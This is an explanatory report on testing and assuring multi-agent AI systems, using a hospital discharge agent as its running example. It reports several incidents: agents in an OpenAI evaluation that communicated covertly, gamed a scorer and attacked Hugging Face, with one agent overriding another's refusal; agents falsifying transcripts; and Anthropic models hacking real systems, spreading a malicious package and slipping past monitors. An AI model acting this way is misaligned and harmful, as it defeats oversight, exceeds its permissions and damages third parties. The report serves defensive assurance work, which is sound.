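Independence is a strong assumption. Engineers who design backup systems have a simple model for cases where it fails, known as the common-cause or beta-factor model. It divides each reviewer's miss rate *q* into a share *β* that comes from a cause affecting every reviewer at once, and a remainder that is independent. With *k* reviewers,

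P(all miss) ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ᵏ

If half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause (*β* = 0.5), with *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, the chance that all three reviewers miss an error is 0.05 + 0.05³, or about 5%. That is 50 times the figure for independent reviewers. If 2% of the hospital's 200 daily orders contain an error, the reviewers face 1,460 errors a year. They would let through about 73 of them, compared with one or two if they were independent.

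Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps very little after the second. A second reviewer reduces the misses from 10% to 5.25%, a third reduces them only to 5.01%, and even ten would miss 5%. If the reviewers shared a tenth of their misses instead of half, three of them would miss about 1.1%.

The shared cause may be the model the agents run on. Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure covers only the questions that both got wrong, so it is not *β*, but it shows why two matching answers are weaker confirmation than they appear. The cause may also lie outside the models. If the patient's record still lists last month's dose, three reviewers from three companies will all approve that dose.

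Reviewing agents also become less independent when they can see each other's answers, because language models tend to move towards the majority view. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding each agent's answer from the others at first, varying the order in which agents contribute, and using different models and prompts.

The hospital can estimate *β* with a seeded test, in which the three reviewers check 1,000 orders with known errors. Suppose each reviewer misses about 100. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same order only about once. If all three miss the same 50 orders, about half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, and the hospital should count the three reviewers as little better than two in the assurance case.

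Extra agents are more useful when they can divide a job into separate parts and something other than another agent can check the result. Coding often meets both conditions, since agents can write different functions at the same time and tests can check the finished program. Planning one patient's discharge is less suitable, because the medicines, the transport and the home visit all depend on the same date. Before adopting four agents, a hospital should test whether they do better than one agent with all the tools on the same cases.

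### Separation that failed

The hospital treats its 200 daily runs as separate jobs. OpenAI made a similar assumption in July 2026, when it launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate through a shared service that supplied software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

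Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents' scores did not improve, because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check they were trying to defeat.

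In this case, having many agents did help. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

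The agents also changed each other's decisions. One stopped because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

In a separate summary of the investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Agents that run on the same model may share a tendency to cheat when a task is impossible, and these agents may also have persuaded each other. Either would lead hundreds of agents to make similar choices, so we can't tell from the incident how much each factor contributed.

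A single shared service was enough to connect the 1,200 agents, which form 719,400 pairs, although a plan of the test would have shown no links between them. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this, because each would have had no other agent to find. Once the agents were sharing answers and plans, their results were also no longer independent, as with runs that share a memory.

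OpenAI had some warning. In late May, a team there had noticed an agent leaving messages and had also seen some forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know what this meant. They rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, eight days after most of the agents then using the board had joined the attack.

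The incident does not show how often a hospital's agents would do the same, because these agents were capable hackers running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. The investigation was also limited to six days on site, and Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm its report.

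Those limits cast little doubt on the failure of separation, and a hospital's agents could share information without any hacking. The assessor should list every service that two supposedly separate runs can both reach, including package stores, log folders, job queues and free-text notes in patient records. A tester can then put a harmless invented phrase into one run and search for it in everything the second run reads. Part of this test should use tasks that neither agent can complete, because at OpenAI the agents that went looking for help were usually those with impossible tasks. The agents also need an acceptable way to give up, such as the delegation policy's rule to stop after three failed attempts.

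### Finding out which agent caused the harm

With one agent, an investigator can usually follow a single record from the request to the harm. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why this is difficult with several agents. Part of the record may be missing. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable.

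Suppose a patient goes home and takes two blood thinners, the old one and its replacement. The discharge agent had written "continue anticoagulant, new tablets from Friday". The pharmacy agent supplied both because neither order cancelled the other. The community care agent then put both on the nurse's list. Each agent's log shows a sensible response to the message it received. A delegation token could identify all three agents, but it would not record how each interpreted the word "continue". Reid and colleagues recommend logging each message along with what each agent inferred from it.

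Investigators can then replay the case in a copy of the system, correcting one message at a time. If a clearer instruction from the discharge agent prevents the double dose in 19 of 20 replays, and a query from the pharmacy agent prevents it in 18 of 20, either change would usually have been enough. Blaming only one agent would leave the other weakness in place. For the same reason, the hospital should decide in advance which person is accountable for each part of the process.

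When several organisations are involved, they must be able to match their records. They need a common run number, identities that each can verify, and a log that nobody can change unnoticed. Each organisation can sign the part that covers its own agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature commits the organisation to its account but doesn't prove that the action took place. The hospital should therefore compare the pharmacy's signed record of a delivery with the ward's record of receiving it.

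If the care company's clock is three minutes behind the hospital's and an agent takes 20 actions a minute, investigators could put 60 actions in the wrong order and mistake an effect for its cause. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of the messages they studied, and they warn that those times may contain small errors.

An agent's own transcript is also not enough. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. Greenblatt adds that they did not see agents alter the underlying source of the transcripts during the period they examined. The shared log should therefore come from software that the agents cannot write to, and traces from the receiving end are a useful check on it.

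### Keeping agents apart and stopping them together

The surest way to limit a group of agents is to remove links it doesn't need. The transport agent doesn't need to read the pharmacy agent's files, and two patients' runs don't need to share a working folder. OpenAI has responded to the incident by building more isolated environments for running untrusted code, along with network controls meant to prevent one compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal systems. But a hospital's agents still need some information from each other. If the community care agent cannot see that the transport is late, someone has to tell it, so the hospital should replace the links it removes with a few narrow, monitored ones.

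Isolation also limits the spread of false memories, which can pass from one agent to another through a shared store. Reid and colleagues suggest that a record of where information came from should stay with it at every handover. The care agent could then tell a doctor's instruction from another agent's guess, as long as the software, not the model, records the source.

Stopping an agent may not stop all its work, because any helpers it started may continue. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop order pass automatically from each agent to all those it started, with time limits and a maximum number of agents in case the order fails to arrive. At OpenAI, the agent that began the message board passed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. A stop order sent only from each agent to its helpers would have missed the second agent, which was not a helper of the first.

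A group of agents also needs a safe shutdown sequence. If the hospital stops the discharge agent first, the pharmacy agent may treat the lack of a reply as a failed order and send the order again. It is safer to block new orders at the pharmacy, then stop the agents, and then hand the open tasks to staff.

The hospital cannot switch off an agent that belongs to the care company. It can refuse the agent's requests and stop sending it information, but only the company can cancel a visit the agent has already arranged with a subcontractor. The contract should therefore name someone at the company who can stop the agent at any hour, and specify how long that may take. Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before actions that are hard to reverse take effect.

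Somebody also has to decide to stop the group before the evidence is complete. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At 20 actions a minute each, the hospital's four agents could take 2,400 actions in that time. The hospital should immediately hold anything that affects medicines and use the 30 minutes to decide about the rest. Even a false alarm will leave nurses to arrange the waiting discharges by hand, so the hospital should rehearse that work as well as the shutdown.

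### Removing, corrupting and delaying one agent

Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults where agents meet, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. For the hospital, the basic tests might look like this:

| Fault | Example | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent | The community care agent never replies | The run stops before transport leaves, and a named nurse takes over |
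| Corrupt an agent | The pharmacy agent confirms the wrong patient's medicines | Another check catches the mismatch before delivery |
| Delay an agent | The transport agent's confirmation arrives after the run has passed to a nurse | Nobody books a second car, and the nurse sees the late reply |

The corrupted message should look plausible. The errors in the AI Village and in the debates spread because they resembled ordinary statements, whereas a filter will catch a garbled reply. In some tests, the faulty agent should also stand by its claim when another agent questions it.

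Four agents with three faults each make 12 single-fault tests. Testing faults in two agents at once adds 54 more, because there are six pairs of agents with nine fault combinations each. Repeating all 66 tests 20 times takes 1,320 runs, a little less than the discharge agent's normal workload for a week. With 20 agents the same plan would take 35,400 runs, so testers would have to concentrate on the pairs that could harm a patient. The tests are good at finding weak points in the design but not at showing that the failure rate is low. If a test is repeated 20 times without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

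Testers should measure what reaches the patient as well as what each agent does. Suppose the pharmacy agent sends 100 wrong confirmations. The discharge agent questions 70 and a nurse stops 20 more, so ten patients would receive the wrong medicines. If the hospital then adds an agent that summarises confirmations for the nurse, and the nurse stops only five, 25 patients would. The new agent may have summarised every message accurately but left out the detail that had made the nurse suspicious.

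All of this requires the real agents, or close copies, in one test environment. Within a single organisation the obstacle is mostly cost, but an outside care company may be unwilling to lend its agent. Mirto and colleagues found that published work on validating multi-agent systems relies mainly on benchmarks, which are unlikely to include this pair of agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that the contract require joint tests in a shared environment. If that isn't possible, the hospital can build several imitations of the outside agent, including one that is slow, one that misreads dates and one that never reports its errors. Tests with imitations are only as good as the hospital's guesses about the real agent, so the hospital should limit the first weeks of live use to a few patients and have a nurse telephone the care company to confirm each visit.

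## Testing whole runs and judging how much the results show

Testing the hospital's four agents together produces whole runs. Testers have to choose which runs to try, decide what counts as a failure, and judge how far the results support a claim about the ward. These tasks were easier for the static drafting model, because a tester could pick 520 old cases at random and check each draft for a missing allergy.

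### Choosing scenarios from hazards

Testers can start from a harm and work backwards. One hazard of the discharge agent is that a patient goes home with the wrong dose of a blood thinner. This could happen in several ways:

- A doctor changes the dose just after the agent has read the record.
- The pharmacy's reply is slow, and the agent orders again.
- A scanned letter contains a hidden instruction to change the dose.
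- Two tools use different units.

Each of these becomes a scenario with a starting state, a fault and a step the agent must not take. In the first, the record changes between two steps, and the agent must not send the old dose. A test on 20 routine discharges would probably include none of these conditions.

Testers also need to vary the scenarios. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times and reworded each instruction in five ways. They also gave tools a 20% chance of failing, renamed fields and changed date formats. If the hospital tries 40 scenarios in five wordings, under four conditions (normal, slow reply, failed tool and renamed field), with five repeats of each, it needs 4,000 runs. That is 20 days of the agent's normal workload, though testers can run many simulated copies at once.

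These scenarios deliberately include many problems, so the agent's failure rate in them is not its failure rate on the ward. If 80 of the 4,000 runs fail, the hospital learns which situations the agent fails in, but it can't conclude that 2% of discharges will go wrong. To estimate the failure rate on the ward, testers need a second set of cases, picked at random from recent discharges.

### Scoring the steps as well as the ending

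The agent that wrongly restored a phone line passed its benchmark because the benchmark scored only the outcome. The same can happen in Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), an early and influential test of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to change the database of a shop or an airline. A run passes if the final database matches the one correct result and the agent has given the customer the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

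Suppose 950 of 1,000 test discharges end correctly. In 30 of those 950, the agent ordered medicines before it read the allergy list, but the patient happened to have no relevant allergy. Scoring only outcomes gives a 95% success rate. On the ward, the same fault would occur about six times a day, and eventually one of those patients would have a relevant allergy.

The hospital should therefore record, for each run, whether the discharge ended correctly, whether the agent attempted a forbidden step, whether another safeguard blocked it, and whether the agent recovered. It should count blocked attempts separately because the safeguard may not be there in a later run.

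A short program can check the order of steps, but deciding whether a letter would mislead a family doctor takes a clinician or a second model acting as judge. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to look for broken rules and list its use as a limitation of their study. The hospital can test such a judge on 100 runs with known faults. If the judge detects 80 of the faulty runs, the true failure rate is about a quarter higher than the rate it reports.

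### Capability, reliability and safety

An agent is capable of a task if it can do it at all, and reliable if it can do it repeatedly, including when a nurse words the request differently. Safety concerns the harm the agent does while attempting the task, including when it fails. An agent that hands every case back to a nurse would be safe and consistent, but it would complete no tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues measure several of these properties separately from average success. Consistency is whether repeated runs give similar results, and robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers use "safety" narrowly to mean how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is.

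The formulas need careful reading. For a task with success rate *p*, outcome consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²

A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36 for consistency. A task scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, so an agent that always orders the wrong dose also scores 1.

The safety score is 1 minus the share of runs with a violation times the average severity of those violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. A system scores 0.99 whether 4% of its runs contain a low-severity violation or 1% contain a high-severity one, so an assessor should ask for the number of violations at each level. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

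The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Most still performed well when tools failed or fields were renamed, but some did much worse when only the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

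These results cover only two benchmarks, each tested with one set of surrounding software, and stronger models have come out since. The customer-service benchmark supplied just 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. A hospital that writes its own scenarios should have a clinician check the answer key before attributing a failure to the agent.

### What repeated success measures

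If each step of a run succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any failed step ruins the run, then the chance of completing 50 steps is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. The discharge agent's seven steps would give 93%, which still means about 14 failed runs a day. To complete 50 steps 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time, or fail only once in 5,000.

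The same multiplication applies to repeated runs. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Yao and colleagues built their measure, pass^k, around this idea. It is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task succeeded in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With nine successes in ten trials, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate for two attempts is 80%.

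The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works, but not a ward ordering a blood thinner, which can't send eight orders and keep the best. An agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6% but a pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, of 0.4%. A supplier could truthfully report either figure, so the hospital should check which one it has been given.

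In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and roughly 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been only 1.9%. It was higher because GPT-4o completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

A 90% average could mean that every discharge has a 10% chance of failing, in which case pass^8 is 43%. It could also mean that nine patients in ten always get a correct discharge and the tenth never does, which makes pass^8 90%. The difference matters to an assessor because the second agent is easier to make safe, provided the hospital can identify in advance the patients it would fail and give those cases to a nurse.

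*CAST* (2026) still applies the measure to τ-bench and to τ-trait, an extension with more varied simulated customers and a telehealth setting.

### How many clean runs are enough

The method used to bound the drafting model's omission rate also applies to whole runs. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | On the ward, at 200 runs a day |
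|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 150 days of live work. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

All those runs must use the same configuration. If each of the agent's eight optional tools changes twice a year, about six or seven changes will occur in 150 days, and the 256 possible tool sets add still more configurations. Thirty thousand runs on a single configuration are therefore practical only in simulation.

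The sums also rest on assumptions that agents often break:

- **Independent steps.** A wrong discharge date spoils every later booking, so errors come in clusters. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. If it repairs half its errors, the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 60% to 78%.
- **Independent runs.** Runs that share a memory or a message board can all fail for the same reason, and 300 of them may be worth far fewer.
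- **The same mix of cases.** If 15 of the 300 test patients take two interacting drugs, clean results for those 15 still allow a failure rate of 18% in that group.
- **A perfect scorer.** If the judge misses a fifth of failures, 300 runs with none reported allow a true rate of about 1.25%.
- **Fresh cases.** Suppose testers find a fault, fix it and run the same 300 cases again. A clean result now shows mainly that the fix works on those cases.

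The calculation is still useful for rejecting claims that have too little evidence behind them. Even if every assumption holds, 300 clean runs are only about a hundredth of the number required to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### What researchers have tested

Published studies help more with some of these questions than with others. Mirto and colleagues sorted their 262 papers by main concern: 105 were about behaviour, 61 about safety, 47 about multi-agent systems, 35 about regulation and 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. Of the 105 on behaviour, 97 contributed a benchmark and none an assurance case. Of all 262 papers, 175 used simulated environments and 54 used real ones. Only 40 dealt with persistent memory.

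One reviewer did all the screening, starting from 4,767 records, and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected ones, so the number of relevant papers left out is unknown. A second reviewer independently sorted the 262 papers by main concern and agreed on 86% of them, but put only ten in the group on validity over time. Nobody repeated the counts of simulated and real environments. IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, supplied half of the records that came from a single source. Without the papers found only there, 152 remain, and six of those are mainly about validity over time.

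Mirto and colleagues found a shortage of work on validity over time in every recount they tried, although these counts do not measure quality. A supplier who follows the published literature closely may have good evidence about how an agent behaves when first deployed but very little about how it behaves six months later.

### When a model detects the test

Simulated tests can mislead when used on language models, which sometimes write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test and then act differently. A news article from the brokerage Upstox quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as finding a "moderate effect" of this kind. The model generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected scrutiny. Anthropic did not think the effect was hiding important problems, partly because it also had evidence from pilot use and from studying the model's internal workings.

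Models can also behave worse when they think a situation is fake. In September 2026, Anthropic tested several models on a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way, which was correct because the whole exercise was a simulation. The rates are probably also higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

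A test score can therefore be too good or too bad, so an assessor cannot assume that live behaviour will always be worse. The hospital can measure how much the agent reacts to signs of a test. Testers run the same 300 discharges in two versions. In the first, patients have names such as "Test Patient 3" and the dummy pharmacy replies instantly. In the second, the names, delays and untidy notes look like those of a normal working day. If the agent skips the allergy check in six runs of the first version and 18 of the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital should rely on the second result.

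Finding no difference between the versions would be weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both as tests. Comparing both with the first weeks of live use helps. Anthropic also suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. An agent on a hospital ward might then take an odd-looking record as a sign of a simulation and act carelessly towards a real patient, so some scenarios should contain genuine but strange cases.

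### Tests that reached real systems

The second threat to a test is that its environment may not be fully isolated. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports the findings from 141,006 runs. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

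| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store of Python software; 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into a real company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real |
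| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic had missed the fourth case, from January, because its first search overlooked a set of runs with internet access. It disclosed the case in September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

The connection was open all along, so none of the attacks involved a clever escape. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. A lack of outside complaints is therefore poor evidence that a test environment is sealed.

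Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By 9 September it had withdrawn much of that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reasoning biased towards continuing the task and to recklessness in pursuing it.

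Replays also showed that the most reassuring result was unusual for the model. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the internal model had stopped in one run. When researchers later replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts, according to Anthropic's September assessment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute's testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites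 belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Testing before release had given no warning, partly because Anthropic, by its own account, had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A small difference between two versions of Mythos 5 had also looked like noise. Anthropic had trained one of them with some extra exercises in respecting boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers the choice a mistake. A result within the usual variation can still be a real decline, and the remedy is to run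 more tests before deciding.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in automated scoring. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the internal model's case, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm. A hospital that uses a model to judge runs should score each run twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and have a person read any run where the scores disagree.

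Even though the discharge agent does no hacking, its tests could still reach live systems. For example, a tester might replace the pharmacy with a dummy but forget to replace the family doctors' real email addresses. Before each round of tests, someone should use the agent's own credentials to try to reach every live system from inside the test environment, and every attempt should fail. Network access should be blocked by default, and the test should stop automatically if logs kept outside the environment show that anything got through. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have helped. Such a statement is easy to add, but it can't replace the network block.

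### What each method can establish

Simulation is the only practical way to get thousands of runs on one configuration and to try faults that would be dangerous on a ward. It can support an estimate of the failure rate for the simulated mix of patients, staff and tools, but other methods have to cover what the simulation leaves out.

| Method | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How often the agent fails under the simulated conditions | That the ward matches those conditions |
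| Red-teaming | That a particular failure is possible | How often it will happen, or that no others exist |
| Staged release | How the agent behaves with real staff and patients | That rare failures are absent |
| Formal verification | That a rule holds in every possible run of a model of the system | That the real software matches the model |

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Ghosh and colleagues red-teamed an NVIDIA research assistant in an isolated environment, using other AI models to generate attacks. They released full records of 10,796 runs, including about 2,600 security attacks with defences on and a similar number with them off. Comparing the two sets can show how much the defences help against those attacks. Real attackers will choose different ones, so the hospital should not use success rates from these tests, or from seeded-memory tests,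 to predict how often real attacks will succeed.

A staged release exposes the agent to real work gradually. The hospital could begin by letting the agent plan every discharge without carrying anything out, and compare its plans with what staff did. The agent could then handle 20 patients a day, with a clinician approving each action. Each correction by the clinician has to count as a failure of the agent, or the results will measure the agent and clinician together. At 20 runs a day, 300 clean runs take 15 days, but 30,000 would take more than four years. A staged release therefore can't support a claim about rare failures before the agent has changed many times.

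Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from pilot to full use, and requiring higher scores as human review decreases. For the discharge agent, this matters most when an approval step is removed, because the errors a clinician used to catch will then reach patients even if the agent's error rate stays the same.

Formal verification, the kind of check that could find the deadlock between the pharmacy and transport agents, covers every possible run of a model of the system, including runs that nobody thought to test. The rule from Allegrini and colleagues that every request eventually receives a response is a liveness property. They also include safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. For a medicine order, the hospital could write

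A[¬*send* W *approve*]

In every possible run (A), the order is not sent (¬*send*) unless and until a clinician approves it (W, for "weak until"). If the model breaks the rule, a model checker produces the sequence of steps that led to the violation.

The result can still mislead if the formula requires only that approval come before sending. If a doctor approves 5 mg and the agent changes the order to 10 mg before sending it, the formula is still satisfied. To catch this, the hospital has to write a rule that requires approval of the specific patient, drug and dose, and include later edits in the model. Even then, the proof covers only the order-handling software. Nobody has a formula for "the patient is well enough to go home", and the language model's choices are too varied to enumerate.

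The hospital can reduce that problem by enforcing the rules that are most dangerous to break outside the language model. If a gateway holds every medicine order until it has a matching approval, the proof applies whatever the agent proposes. Testers then need to confirm that the installed gateway behaves as the proof assumes, by sending it orders with no approval, an expired approval, and an approval for a different dose. They should also try to order from the pharmacy by every other route the agent can reach, since a proof about the gateway gives little assurance if the agent can send an order by email.

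## Building the safety argument and keeping it valid

The assurance case has to show how three separate facts together justify using the agent on a ward: the gateway blocks unapproved orders, a search found no planted memories, and the agent was tested on 3,000 simulated discharges. The hospital has to withdraw that justification when the facts stop being true.

### A compact case for the discharge agent

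The hospital should start with a much smaller claim than "the discharge agent is safe". In this constructed case, with invented results, persistent memory is off and staff have put ten useful lessons in the prompt. A gateway holds medicine orders, requests for home visits and letters until a clinician approves them. The top claim is:

> Version 14 of the discharge agent is acceptably safe for preparing up to 20 adult discharges a day on one surgical ward for 90 days, if a doctor has already approved each discharge.

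"Version 14" means one exact combination of model, prompt, harness, tools and permissions. The claim doesn't cover children or transfers to other hospitals. For medicines, the medical director has defined "acceptably safe" as a seriously wrong order going to the pharmacy in fewer than 1 in 500 discharges. Before the agent, the ward's rate was about 1 in 300, according to a review of old notes. Lee and colleagues point out that many of the human or automated systems that serve as baselines for AI never went through formal certification, so a reviewer should also check how the hospital counted the old errors.

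| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: the agent can open only the records of the nurse's 12 patients, and no order leaves without a matching approval | The records service refused the other 3,988 records; the gateway refused every order with a missing, expired or altered approval | No other route leads to the records or the pharmacy | A working password in a log, or a pharmacy order with no approval |
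| Memory: nothing from one patient's run reaches another's | Testers planted invented phrases in 50 runs and found none in what other runs read | Testers know every place the agent both writes to and reads from | A planted phrase in another patient's run |
| Dependencies: a changed tool definition stops the run, and staff find changed replies within a week | The software compares definitions before each run; staff send test inputs weekly | The supplier's test mode behaves like the live tool | A wrong reply on the ward that the test mode does not reproduce |
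| Coordination: if another agent is silent, late or wrong, a nurse takes over before the patient leaves | 66 fault tests, each run 20 times | The imitation of the care company's agent resembles the real one | An agent that acts without a request, or a patient at home without care |
| Medicine orders: fewer than 1 discharge in 500 sends a seriously wrong order | 3,000 simulated discharges, and 40 planted errors for clinicians to catch | Simulated patients resemble the ward's, and clinicians review orders as they did in the test | Five wrong orders in 30 days |

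The hospital connects these sub-claims to the top claim by listing the serious harms the agent could cause and tracing each to at least one row. For example, a patient being sent home without care falls under coordination. The top claim therefore also fails if someone identifies a serious harm that no row covers.

The claim in the authority row is weaker than the delegation policy. The policy forbids the agent to open any other patient's record, but the records service blocks only records outside the nurse's list of 12. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, October 2026), a paper on the security of agentic systems, proposes a register of "residual unknowns", which would include this gap. Each entry lists the claim it affects, the person responsible and the action it should prompt. Entries can also expire, because a gap that the hospital tolerates in a 90-day trial may be unacceptable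 in permanent use.

Dykstra sets six conditions for relying on a system that nobody fully understands: a stated scope with its assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a responsible person, visible unknowns, information that people can act on, and upkeep as the system changes. The table meets the first two. It still needs a named owner for each row, because listing only "the hospital" doesn't identify whom to call about a missing home visit.

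### A link that fails

In the 3,000 simulated discharges, the agent proposed eight seriously wrong medicine orders, or 0.27%. Clinicians reviewed 40 orders in which testers had planted errors, and missed ten. If they also miss a quarter of the agent's own errors, a seriously wrong order would go out in about 1 in 1,500 discharges. Even multiplying the upper ends of the two 95% ranges, 0.48% and 39%, gives 0.19%, just under the limit of 0.2%.

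The multiplication assumes that clinicians spot the agent's own errors as easily as planted ones. A reviewer can check this assumption by asking what the clinicians saw on their screens. Each order appeared beside a short summary written by the agent. The testers altered the orders after the agent wrote the summaries, so a planted dose of 10 mg appeared next to a summary that gave 5 mg. When the agent misreads a record, the order and the summary agree, so clinicians have no mismatch to notice.

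Suppose the hospital repeats the test with summaries that match the wrong orders, and clinicians miss 30 of the 40. The estimate rises to 1 in 500, which leaves no margin, and the pessimistic figure is about 1 in 240. The sub-claim and the top claim no longer have enough support. To fix this, the gateway could fetch the dose from the patient's record and display it next to the order. The hospital would then have to run the test again, and an error in the record would still get through.

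Dykstra warns about evidence that comes from the same workflow it is meant to check. If an agent writes a patch, the tests for it and the summary of the results, reviewers are relying on the agent's own evidence that the patch works. Dykstra also uses the term "liability sink" for a person who is responsible for a decision but unable to judge it. A clinician who sees only an agent's summary is close to that position.

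### Limits outside the model and evidence about the model

The authority row depends on software that the model cannot alter, while the medicine row depends on what the model and the clinicians did in tests. Pustozerova and colleagues cite security researchers who argue that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and make the surrounding system enforce the rules. The records service refuses requests for the 3,988 records regardless of which model sends them or what instructions that model has read in a scanned letter.

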